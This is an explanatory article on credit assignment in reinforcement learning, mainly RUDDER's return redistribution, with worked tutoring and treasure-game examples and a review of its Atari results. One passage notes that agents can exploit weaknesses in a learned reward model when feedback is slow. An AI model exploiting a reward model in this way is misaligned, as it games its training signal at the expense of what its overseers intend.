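# Non-Markovian reward models and return redistribution for delayed outcomes

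## Delayed outcomes, credit assignment and rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score called a reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. This works best when the reward immediately follows the action, but rewards are often delayed. A chess program may play dozens of moves after its opening before it wins or loses, the effect of a medical treatment may not be clear for months, and a person who watches a robot for a minute may give a single verdict on the whole minute. The agent must then work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli,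 Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The survey finds that researchers agree on the informal idea but have not settled on a mathematical definition.

One remedy, return redistribution, spreads the late judgment back over the steps that led to it. Another is to fit a non-Markovian reward model, which models the judgment using the history of the behaviour as well as the present moment. Both build on a few older ideas.

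### One exam, a hundred decisions

A tutor has sixty days to prepare a pupil for a language exam. On the first day she either gives a diagnostic test or goes straight to grammar exercises. She then makes about a hundred more decisions about what to practise, what to repeat and when to move on. The exam mark, out of 100, is the only evaluation of the course.

The state is the situation at the moment of a decision: what the pupil has mastered so far and how many days remain. The action is what the tutor does next. Her policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The full sequence of states and actions from the first lesson to the exam is a trajectory, or episode, and a short stretch of it is a segment. Every action earns a reward, which here is zero after each lesson until the mark arrives. The return from step $t$ onwards adds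 the rewards up:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps further off keeps 37% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.003% at $\gamma = 0.9$. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting mostly shrinks the signal that reaches the early actions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which presents a method for delayed rewards, therefore uses $\gamma = 1$, so that the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

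The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the average return that the policy earns from there. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose the tutor opens with the diagnostic test for half of her pupils, and those pupils average 61 marks while the others average 60. The value of the opening state is 60.5, the advantage of the test is +0.5, and the advantage of skipping it is −0.5. Pignatelli and colleagues describe action values as a key proxy for the influence of an action, and the advantage compares an action's value with that of the agent's usual behaviour.

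However, the tutor sees only one mark per pupil, never an average, and each mark also reflects everything else that happened in those sixty days.

### Learning a value from late rewards

The plainest way to estimate a value is to wait for the end of the episode and move the estimate some of the way towards the return that actually came:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is Monte Carlo learning. Its target is right on average, so the method is unbiased, and a delay does nothing to change that. The trouble is noise. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a return is the sum of many random rewards along a random path, which gives the estimate a very high variance, and the learner cannot update anything until the episode ends.

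Temporal-difference learning, TD for short, does not wait. After one step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines bootstrapping, which has a different meaning in statistics, as updating one value estimate from another instead of from a complete realised return. The resulting target has lower variance because it depends on a single step, but any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ biases it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade of some bias for less variance.

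Delay makes the bias in TD estimates slow to shrink. Suppose every pupil passes through the same hundred states, all the estimates start at zero and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first pupil's mark changes only the estimate for the last state. The second pupil's course carries a little of that change one state further back. The estimate for the first state stays at zero until the hundredth pupil and reaches half its correct value only at about the thousandth. Monte Carlo learning would change it after the first pupil. Versions of TD that carry each error back over several steps shorten the wait. In this chain the wait grows in proportion to the delay, whereas Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a theorem in which the number of TD updates grows exponentially with the delay.

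How much variance does bootstrapping save? *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) works this out for an outcome $S$ that is either success (1) or failure (0). Write $p_t$ for the probability of success given the state at step $t$. The law of total variance splits the noise in the final outcome into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S \mid s_t) = \mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1} \mid s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1}) \mid s_t\,]$$

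Monte Carlo targets include both parts of the variance. An ideal TD target, which uses the true $p_{t+1}$, has the same average but includes only the first part. If a pupil's chance of passing is 50% today and will be either 45% or 55% tomorrow, the Monte Carlo variance is 0.25 and the ideal TD variance is 0.0025, a hundredth as much. The same work compared the two targets on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. The TD version tracked progress through a task much more consistently. Monte Carlo regression gave high rewards throughout a successful trajectory and hardly distinguished an uncertain early state from one close to completion. But the hundredfold reduction requires the true $p_{t+1}$. A learner that starts from nothing does not have it, and with a long delay it may not have a decent estimate for a long time.

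TD learning is also biased when the state leaves out history that affects the outcome, and more data does not remove this bias. Suppose ten pupils reach the same midway state and six of them pass the exam. Only one of the ten began with a diagnostic test, and that pupil failed. Monte Carlo learning estimates the chance of passing after the test as 0, from that one case. TD, run over the same ten records until its estimates settle, gives 0.6, because the test led to the midway state and six in ten pass from there. If the midway state captures everything that matters for the exam, 0.6 is the better estimate, since it draws on all ten pupils. If the test had a lasting effect that the midway state does not record, TD will miss that effect however many pupils are added.

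### Rewards that depend on history

This requirement is called the Markov property. The present state must hold all the information from the past that bears on what comes next. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on what happened earlier in the trajectory. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) formalized this idea with a reward function that takes the whole history $\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle$ as its input instead of $s_n$ alone. In the paper's example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. Two deliveries can look identical at the moment of delivery even though only one was requested and should be rewarded.

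*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), by Early, Bewley and colleagues, describes a navigation task in which an agent moves on a plane with a treasure zone and a key zone. The treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already visited the key zone, but the state contains only the agent's position $(x, y)$. Suppose the reward is 1 per step for an agent with the key, and half of the recorded visits to the treasure were made with the key. A Markovian reward model must predict the same reward for both kinds of visit. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for every visit, and an agent that maximises this predicted reward will go straight to the treasure and never fetch the key.

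One extra variable repairs this. Let $k$ start at 0 and switch to 1, for good, when the agent enters the key zone. In the larger state $(x, y, k)$ the reward is simply $k$ inside the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere. It depends on the current state alone, so it is Markovian again, and all the standard algorithms apply. Early and colleagues write the general form as

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

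where $h$ is a hidden state that accumulates over the trajectory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it. The hidden state may be a fact about the world, such as the key, or a fact about the person judging, such as a mood that an early blunder has soured.

They tested how much memory matters by training networks to predict the returns of whole trajectories. On the key task, a network without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76, against 0.36 to 0.49 for three recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The labels came from the true reward function rather than from people, so the result shows only what such a model can recover from clean data. Agents that received the correct reward but could not observe the hidden state still performed poorly. Giving only the reward model a memory is therefore not enough, because an agent that does not know whether it already holds a key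 cannot decide whether to fetch one.

The amount of memory needed to compute a history-dependent reward varies widely. Bacchus and colleagues point out that a reward for having reached a goal at some time in the past needs a single bit. A reward that depends on whether some condition held exactly $n$ steps ago requires a record of each of the last $n$ steps, and so up to $2^n$ versions of every state, or about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100. Their algorithm builds the enlarged state automatically and can minimise its size, but a person must first write the reward as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements that use terms such as "since" and "previously". Nobody has such a formula for a listener's taste or an examiner's impression, so in those cases the learner must work out from data what to remember.

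Delay and dependence on history are separate properties, although they often occur together. The exam mark comes late but may still be Markovian, if it depends only on what the pupil knows on the day. The reward for the treasure comes immediately but is non-Markovian. A verdict on a whole course of lessons is likely to be both delayed and non-Markovian, because the person giving it remembers moments that no longer show in the final state.

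### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot score it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and recorded which clip they preferred. They trained a network, called a reward model, on these judgments and used it to supply the reward for every step. Training took 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task.

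To get from a choice between clips to a reward for a step, they used the model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model and let $R^i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$ be the sum of its rewards over segment $\sigma^i$. The probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R^1}}{e^{R^1} + e^{R^0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R^1 - R^0)}}$$

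This is a logistic function of the difference in summed rewards. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the odds of a win in the same way. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to fit the predicted probabilities to the recorded choices by minimising the cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%.

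The formula uses only the sum of the rewards in each clip, so moving one unit of reward from the tenth step of a clip to the fortieth doesn't change the predicted choice. A single comparison therefore can't show which steps in a clip were good. The reward model can learn this only because similar states and actions occur in many clips, and some of them appear more often in the preferred clips.

This model assumes that all steps carry equal weight in the judgment and that the reward of a step does not depend on what came before it, as *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) points out. Christiano and colleagues were aware of both assumptions. They noted that leaving out discounting amounts to assuming that the person does not care when things happen in a clip. For Atari games they let the reward depend on the preceding four observations, and they suggested a recurrent network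 for the general case. Little history can build up in a two-second clip, so the assumptions probably did little harm there. They become harder to defend as clips get longer, and Kim and colleagues cite psychological evidence that remarkable moments sway people disproportionately.

Nevertheless, the standard form remains in use. *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent method for noisy preference data, still sums Markovian rewards over a segment and passes the sums through the Bradley-Terry formula. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same formula as the canonical reward model, with one score for a whole completion instead of a sum over steps. This leaves the learning algorithm to assign credit to individual words.

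### Step delay and calendar delay

"Delay" can refer to two quantities. Step delay is the number of decisions between an action and its outcome. Calendar delay is the real time before the outcome, or the judgment on it, arrives. A simulated game may have thousands of steps between a move and the final score and still finish in seconds. A shop that changes one price and waits a month for the sales figures has a step delay of one and a calendar delay of thirty days. The tutor has a step delay of a hundred decisions and a calendar delay of sixty days.

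Most research on credit assignment concerns step delay, because most of it runs in simulators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that researchers can usually generate millions of trajectories at negligible cost, and that "online" means only that the agent gathers new experience and implies nothing about time. The survey contrasts this with a pricing project at the Chinese marketplace Tmall. No accurate simulator of Tmall's customers existed, so the team trained on historical records and then ran field experiments of 15 to 30 days.

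Some arithmetic shows how the two delays combine. Say that the tutor's opening choice shifts the mark by 1 point, and that 100 other decisions each add independent noise with a variance of 1. The mark then has a variance of about 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. If $n$ pupils receive each opening, the difference between the two average marks has a standard error of $\sqrt{200/n}$. For the 1-point effect to equal two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously, this must be 0.5, and so

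$$\frac{200}{n} = 0.25, \qquad n = 800.$$

That makes 1,600 episodes to compare two options for one decision. But with 800 pupils per option, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half of the time. Raising that to 80% of the time takes roughly 1,600 pupils per option.

The step delay determines how many episodes are needed. If the mark depended on 10 other decisions instead of 100, the same comparison would need 80 pupils per option. A method that correctly estimated the contributions of 90 of the 100 other decisions and subtracted them from the mark would also need 80. This reduction is the practical reason for dividing a return among its steps.

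Calendar delay does not change the number 800, but it determines how long the data take to collect. If the tutor teaches one pupil after another, 1,600 sixty-day courses take about 260 years, but if all 1,600 pupils study at the same time, they take sixty days. Large online services can run many courses in parallel, which is the main reason learning from slow outcomes is possible. But parallel episodes do not help with questions that depend on earlier answers. A learner that needs each batch of outcomes before choosing its next policy can make only about six revisions a year, whether the batch holds a thousand pupils or a million.

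The second problem with calendar delay is that the policy may change before the label arrives. Suppose the tutor revises her methods every week. A mark that arrives on day sixty is then for lessons she has since revised eight times. The learner has to work off-policy, that is, estimate the worth of one policy from data that another policy produced. The textbook correction multiplies each return by a ratio, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Over a hundred decisions, this ratio grows to almost 14,000 if the new policy is 10% more likely to take each recorded action, and shrinks to nearly zero if it is 10% less likely. A few trajectories then dominate the estimate. The correction also can't account for actions that the old policy never took, because the data contain no examples of them.

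Fast feedback also helps keep the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training prevented this, because people saw the odd behaviour soon after it appeared and rated it lower. If feedback takes sixty days, the agent can exploit a weakness for that long before the first correction arrives.

The environment changes as well, and reweighting then fails for a more basic reason. The ratio involves only the two policies because the environment's probabilities, such as how pupils respond to a given exercise, appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. They cancel only if they have stayed the same. If the exam board has since rewritten the syllabus, or a different kind of pupil has enrolled, the old marks come from a course that the tutor can no longer teach, and she can't correct them using her records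 of her own choices.

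## RUDDER: paying out changes in the predicted return

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", is a reinforcement learning method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues released in 2018 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. It trains a recurrent network that, at every step, predicts the return of the whole episode, and it rewards each step with the change in that prediction. Similarly, an experienced tutor can often judge a lesson on the day by how much it raises her forecast of the pupil's exam mark.

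### A worked example

Take a short game in which a treasure lies behind a locked door. The return is 1 if the agent gets the treasure and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's present policy picks up the key in a quarter of all episodes. With the key, it opens the door four times out of five and otherwise walks past. The chance of getting the treasure is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 at the start and 0.8 once the agent has the key. A network that has learned these chances makes the following predictions in a successful episode:

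| Step | Action | Predicted return | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the room | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Crosses the room | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Picks up the key | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Walks to the door | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The rewards add up to 1, which is the true return. If the agent picks up the key but then walks past the door, the last prediction falls to 0 and the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0 and −0.8, which add up to 0. Picking up the key still receives 0.6, and walking past the door receives −0.8. Monte Carlo learning would have credited picking up the key with a return of 0.

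In symbols, let $\hat g_t$ be the prediction after the network has received the state and action of step $t$, and set $\hat g_0 = 0$. The redistributed reward is

$$\rho_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

The rewards sum to $\hat g_T$, because every prediction except the last cancels. This sum may not equal the true return $G$, because the network can be wrong and the outcome may depend partly on chance. RUDDER therefore adds a final correction of $G - \hat g_T$. If the network's last prediction in the example had been 0.9, the correction would be 0.1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used a variant that spreads the correction evenly over all steps.

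The correction matters for the guarantees that follow. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a credit assignment paper with its own implementation of RUDDER, gives a formula in which the rewards sum to the network's scaled final prediction. How close that sum is to the true return therefore depends on the network's accuracy.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Changing an agent's rewards can change what it learns to do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use return equivalence to rule out one form of this problem. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every trajectory.

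Redistribution produces strict return equivalence because it moves reward around within a trajectory without changing the total. It also doesn't change how likely a trajectory is, since that depends on the policy and the environment. Each policy therefore keeps the same average return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. By this argument, Theorem 1 of the RUDDER paper states that the original and redistributed processes have the same optimal policies.

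The theorem requires the undiscounted return, $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving a reward 100 steps earlier would almost triple its weight. The agent might then prefer trajectories whose rewards the network happens to assign early.

Theorem 1 holds even for bad redistributions. A network could add a reward of 0.6 for crossing the room and subtract 0.6 at the next step, and the totals would still be right. A learner that adds up all the rewards would eventually learn that these two cancel, but it might need a great many episodes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that learning will reach an optimal policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that proving this is difficult, because learning can settle on a policy that is stable but not optimal.

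### The optimal redistribution

A good redistribution should leave no delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write $\kappa$ for the expected sum of later rewards given the current state and action, and call a redistribution optimal if $\kappa$ is zero at every step. The agent can then judge each action by its immediate reward alone.

The example satisfies this condition. Before the agent reaches the key, the prediction has a 25% chance of rising by 0.6 and a 75% chance of falling by 0.2, so the expected change is zero. At the door, it has an 80% chance of rising by 0.2 and a 20% chance of falling by 0.8, so the expected change is again zero. The same holds for any accurate forecast. If the tutor expected her forecast to be 3 marks higher tomorrow, she should raise it today.

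Theorem 2 makes this exact for a process whose only reward comes at the end. A redistribution is optimal for a policy $\pi$ if and only if the expected reward at each step equals the difference between successive action values of the original process:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side contains the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so the reward is non-Markovian, although it reaches back only one step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this is generally unavoidable, since no Markovian reward can bring $\kappa$ to zero in every problem. RUDDER may thus replace a delayed Markovian reward with an immediate non-Markovian one.

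Part of each change in the forecast does not depend on the agent's action. Suppose a pupil arrives unusually well rested, which alone raises the tutor's forecast by 3 marks. If a grammar lesson would add another mark and a vocabulary lesson would add none, the rewards for the two lessons are 4 and 3. Both rewards include the 3 marks for the good night's sleep, so those marks don't affect the difference between them. In general, under an optimal redistribution, the average reward for an action is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ minus an amount that depends only on the state, so each action has the same advantage as in the original process (Theorem 3). The learner can therefore find the best action by averaging immediate rewards.

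All of this holds for one policy at a time. Suppose the agent in the treasure game improves and now always opens the door when it has the key. The true chance of getting the treasure with the key is now 1, but the network still predicts 0.8. Opening the door brings a further 0.2 every time, with no failures to balance it, so the agent can expect another 0.2 after picking up the key, and part of the reward is delayed again. The total is still correct, so Theorem 1 still holds, but the redistribution is no longer optimal until the network has learned from episodes under the new policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose estimating $\kappa$ and correcting for it in the meantime, but they estimate it by temporal-difference learning, whose slowness with delayed rewards RUDDER was meant to avoid.

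### Training the predictor

A perfect predictor would solve the problem, but the network has to learn from the same late and noisy returns as any other method. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the example of a watch repair workshop to explain why it can still learn from fewer samples. The owner wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is worthwhile. She knows the sale price, but the costs of repair and delivery vary. Some of the delivery cost, such as packing, depends on the brand, and some depends on the weather. Monte Carlo learning averages over all these costs, so it needs many sales before the effect of the weather cancels out. A network trained on complete deliveries can learn to recognise bad weather and attribute the extra cost to it, which leaves much less noise in the comparison between brands.

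The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose cells can store information over many steps. Standard LSTMs have gates that can erase a cell or hide its contents. RUDDER's version omits both kinds of gate, so stored information stays in place. This is meant to keep the prediction level most of the time and make it jump when something important happens. On their conference poster, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare the value of a complex task to a staircase, in which each step up or down marks an achievement, a failure or new information.

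An ordinary feedforward network is less suited to this because it has no memory. It must predict the return from each state separately, and each error produces a false reward. If its errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the differences between consecutive predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.14, even when nothing happened. An LSTM's consecutive predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel. If those errors had a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the differences would fall to 0.014.

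The differences can therefore be useful long before the predictions are accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function, but failed. They explain that predictions early in an episode are hard to learn because so much can still happen. Near the end the outcome is less random, and the network can reduce its error there if it has stored the decisive events from earlier. Storing an event changes the prediction at that moment, even if the prediction is still wrong. In the treasure game, a half-trained network's prediction might go from 0.1 to 0.7 when the agent picks up the key. Both figures are too low by 0.1, but the key still receives the correct credit of 0.6. The method assumes that fitting the return should give the LSTM a memory that is useful for finding the steps that mattered, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe as a hypothesis.

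The choice of training data also helps. RUDDER stores episodes for which the network's prediction was far off in a "lessons buffer" and trains on them more often. The buffer can also hold episodes played by human experts. RUDDER also has a "safe exploration" mode, in which the agent temporarily avoids actions that look poor so that it survives long enough to reach a delayed reward.

### When later states explain away earlier actions

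A network can predict the return accurately and still credit the wrong step. In the treasure game, the state at the door shows that the agent has the key, so the network can predict 1 at the last step from the key and the opened door. Its predictions might then be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The final prediction is correct, but picking up the key gets no credit and opening the door gets 0.8. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. Later states contain the effects of earlier actions, and the network uses those effects instead of the actions that caused them.

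The Markov property creates a problem because a state that holds everything relevant about the past lets the network predict the return without using earlier states. Likewise, a network given everything the pupil knew on the eve of the exam could predict the mark from that alone, without learning which lessons had produced that knowledge.

The remedy is to feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The entry for the key is then 1 when the agent picks it up and 0 at every other step. To predict the return at the end, the network has to detect the event when it happens and store it, and its prediction changes at that step. In theory the differences should be statistically independent, so that earlier events can't be inferred from later differences. RUDDER's training also penalizes errors at every step, which encourages the network to store important events as soon as they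 occur.

Such a clean separation isn't possible in video games. For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the difference between consecutive frames, but also the current frame, which still shows some effects of the past. They attribute RUDDER's poor result in the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

### The comparison with potential-based shaping

Researchers had been adding artificial rewards to guide agents well before RUDDER. The standard way to do so without changing the optimal policies is potential-based shaping. A designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that says how promising each state is, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving to a more promising one:

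$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards sum to the last potential minus the first. If both are zero, shaping leaves the return unchanged and is a special case of reward redistribution, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues show.

According to "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards", the main difference between reward shaping and return redistribution is that shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the episode. If the shaping potential is poor, a TD learner must still propagate that reward back step by step. The paper also notes that shaping uses a fixed potential, whereas RUDDER changes its redistribution as the network learns.

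Redistribution can be very similar to potential-based reward shaping, although the RUDDER poster says it "is not potential-based reward shaping". If the potential is the true value of each state, and zero after the last step, opening the door earns the original reward of 1 plus an extra reward of −0.8, for a total of 0.2, as in RUDDER. The paper mentions that shaping with an exact value function leaves no future reward to expect. In practice nobody has that function at the start, and RUDDER is distinctive in how it approximates it, by training a network with memory on whole episodes.

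### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three tasks, each to expose a weakness in an established approach. They counted how many episodes each method needed to solve a task as the delay grew. RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every other method tested, at every delay.

The first is a grid with a time bomb. The agent can run away at once, which earns small immediate rewards, or first go to the bomb and try to defuse it. It loses a little reward on the way, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Success brings a reward of 1,000 at the end. The poster's graph covers delays of up to about 14 steps. The task is hard for TD methods because the late reward has to propagate back through many states and outweigh the immediate ones.

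In the second task, The Choice, only the first action matters. It determines whether the agent receives a bonus at the end, but the final reward also includes a large random amount that averages zero, which hurts Monte Carlo learning. At a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed an average of 3,520 episodes to learn the task, compared with 10,921 for Monte Carlo learning and 66,141 for Q-learning, a common TD method. At a delay of 50, RUDDER needed 3,884 episodes and Monte Carlo learning needed 73,243.

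The third, Trace-Back, tests shaping. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect the return. Moving up and then right gives an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end, for a total of 100, while any other opening brings 50. RUDDER solved the task in about 1,000 episodes, against about 187,000 for Q-learning. The fastest shaping method needed about 36,000, even though the shaping methods used potentials derived from RUDDER's network. The result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison omits Monte Carlo learning, which can solve this task very quickly, according to the appendix.

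The paper describes RUDDER as exponentially faster than TD methods as the delay increases. Its tables show a large advantage, but not exponential growth in the number of episodes the other methods need. On The Choice, Q-learning needed seven times as many episodes when the delay quadrupled from 10 to 40. On Trace-Back, Q-learning needed 4.2 times as many when the delay doubled from 10 to 20, which is close to quadratic growth. The number of episodes Monte Carlo learning needed on The Choice grew only slightly faster than the delay. The clearest finding is that RUDDER needed hardly any more episodes as the delay increased.

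### Fifty-two Atari games

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and compared the combination with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. Each agent trained on 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. The comparison was fairly careful, since both versions used the same exploration strategy, and the researchers tuned the settings for PPO alone and reused them for RUDDER.

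RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and the baseline on 20. RUDDER finished training with the higher score on 29 games and the baseline on 23. Neither count is strong evidence of a general advantage. If each game were a coin toss between the two methods, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time.

Many of these games reward good actions promptly, so a general advantage was perhaps unlikely. The researchers singled out four games in which high scores depend on delayed rewards. Their poster gives the delay as the number of frames between a reward and the first action related to it. The times below are calculated from the Atari console's rate of 60 frames per second.

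| Game | Delayed event | Delay in frames | Delay in seconds | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Striking the pins | 200 | 3.3 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | Navigating the map | 122 | 2.0 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | Finding the treasure | 150 | 2.5 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | Collecting divers | 272 | 4.5 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

These are large gains, and in Bowling the redistributed reward goes to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins. But the delays are only a few seconds long. The agent acts on every fourth frame, so 272 frames contain 68 decisions, fewer than the tutor makes in a course. Even if the table counts only the frames the agent sees, the longest delay is about 18 seconds.

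The network also never had to process a whole long game, because Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut each game into chunks. The main text gives the chunk length as 500 frames, about 8 seconds of play, but the appendix gives 512 time steps, which would be about 34 seconds if a step is one decision. When a chunk ended before the game did, they used PPO's estimate of future reward in place of the missing outcome. In principle, RUDDER avoids the bias of bootstrapping by learning from completed episodes, but using these estimates reintroduced some of that bias in the Atari experiments.

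The agent combined two advantages, one computed from the original reward and one from the redistributed reward. The weight of the second depended on how well the network had recently predicted returns. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 10, an error of 2 in the final prediction reduced that weight to zero. This protected the agent from a bad predictor, but it also means the scores reflect a mixture of the two rewards.

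RUDDER did badly in some games despite this protection. Its final score in Hero was 15,068 against the baseline's 32,383, which the researchers attribute to spurious rewards from the network. In Gopher, it scored 23,367 against 102,916. In Qbert, the network overfitted to the first levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for its rare rewards, both RUDDER and the baseline scored zero, and redistribution can't help an agent that never earns a reward.

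Arjona-Medina and colleagues list similar limits. Training the LSTM takes extra time, which is wasted if rewards aren't delayed. The network has trouble with very long sequences, and redistribution may introduce disruptive false rewards. In their poster, they suggest replacing the LSTM with transformers or sequence alignment methods from bioinformatics. Other work drops the running prediction and fits per-step rewards to the total by least squares.

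### Learning from a few demonstrations

A neural network usually needs many examples, but in a complex task an agent may almost never succeed by exploring, and people may have recorded only a few successful attempts. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, replaces the LSTM with a profile model, a method from bioinformatics, built from these demonstrations.

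Biologists use multiple sequence alignment to compare related proteins. They write the sequences one below another and insert gaps until matching parts line up. A profile then summarises which elements the sequences share and in what order. Align-RUDDER applies the same procedure to demonstrations to find events that successful attempts share, such as obtaining one tool before another, and uses the profile to redistribute the reward.

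Patil and colleagues report that Align-RUDDER outperformed its competitors on complex artificial tasks with delayed rewards and few demonstrations. In the video game Minecraft, it also succeeded in obtaining a diamond, "though not frequently". The method reduces the number of successful episodes needed, but it depends on those episodes sharing a common structure. If pupils reach a good mark by many unrelated routes, aligning their courses reveals little common structure.

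### Rewards before the outcome arrives

Once its network is trained, RUDDER can reward an action before the outcome is known, because it needs only the predictions immediately before and after the action. The Atari agent received redistributed rewards this way while the game was still in progress. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered using integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to divide a prediction among steps. Both use information from later in the sequence, so they can't reward an action immediately. The variant that spreads the final correction over all steps also has to wait for the outcome.

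For the tutor, this would remove most of the sixty-day wait for feedback on a lesson. If a lesson raises the predicted mark from 60 to 63, she can credit it with 3 marks that evening. But she still needs finished courses and their marks to train the network. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, an LSTM with 16 hidden units starts training only when there are more than 256 episodes, with at least two different returns among them.

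Early rewards also arrive before the final correction, and Theorem 1's guarantee does not hold until that correction comes. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that flashcards add 5 marks. The tutor shifts her lessons towards flashcards and collects the 5 marks each time, with no correction until the first exam. If one new pupil starts every day, sixty pupils will have begun the course by then. The correction of −5 comes on the last day of the first pupil's course, long after the flashcards that caused it, and the network must be retrained on the new marks before it stops rewarding flashcards.

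## Fitting per-step rewards to one score per episode

RUDDER predicts an episode's return at every step and pays out the changes. A simpler approach skips the running prediction and fits a reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ so that its rewards, added up over an episode, come as close as possible to the episode's score. A tutor could do this by assigning a number of marks to each kind of lesson and adjusting the numbers until the sums matched her pupils' exam results. If $G(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$, the aim is to minimise the average squared error

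$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(G(\tau) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Fitting per-step rewards to one score per episode is ordinary regression, except that each data point gives only the sum of many unknown rewards. It assumes that some Markovian reward, summed over the episode, at least approximately equals the score. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) say this is reasonable when the score is the distance a robot runs or the number of products made in a given time. They add that without such structure, a learner might have to try every possible trajectory.

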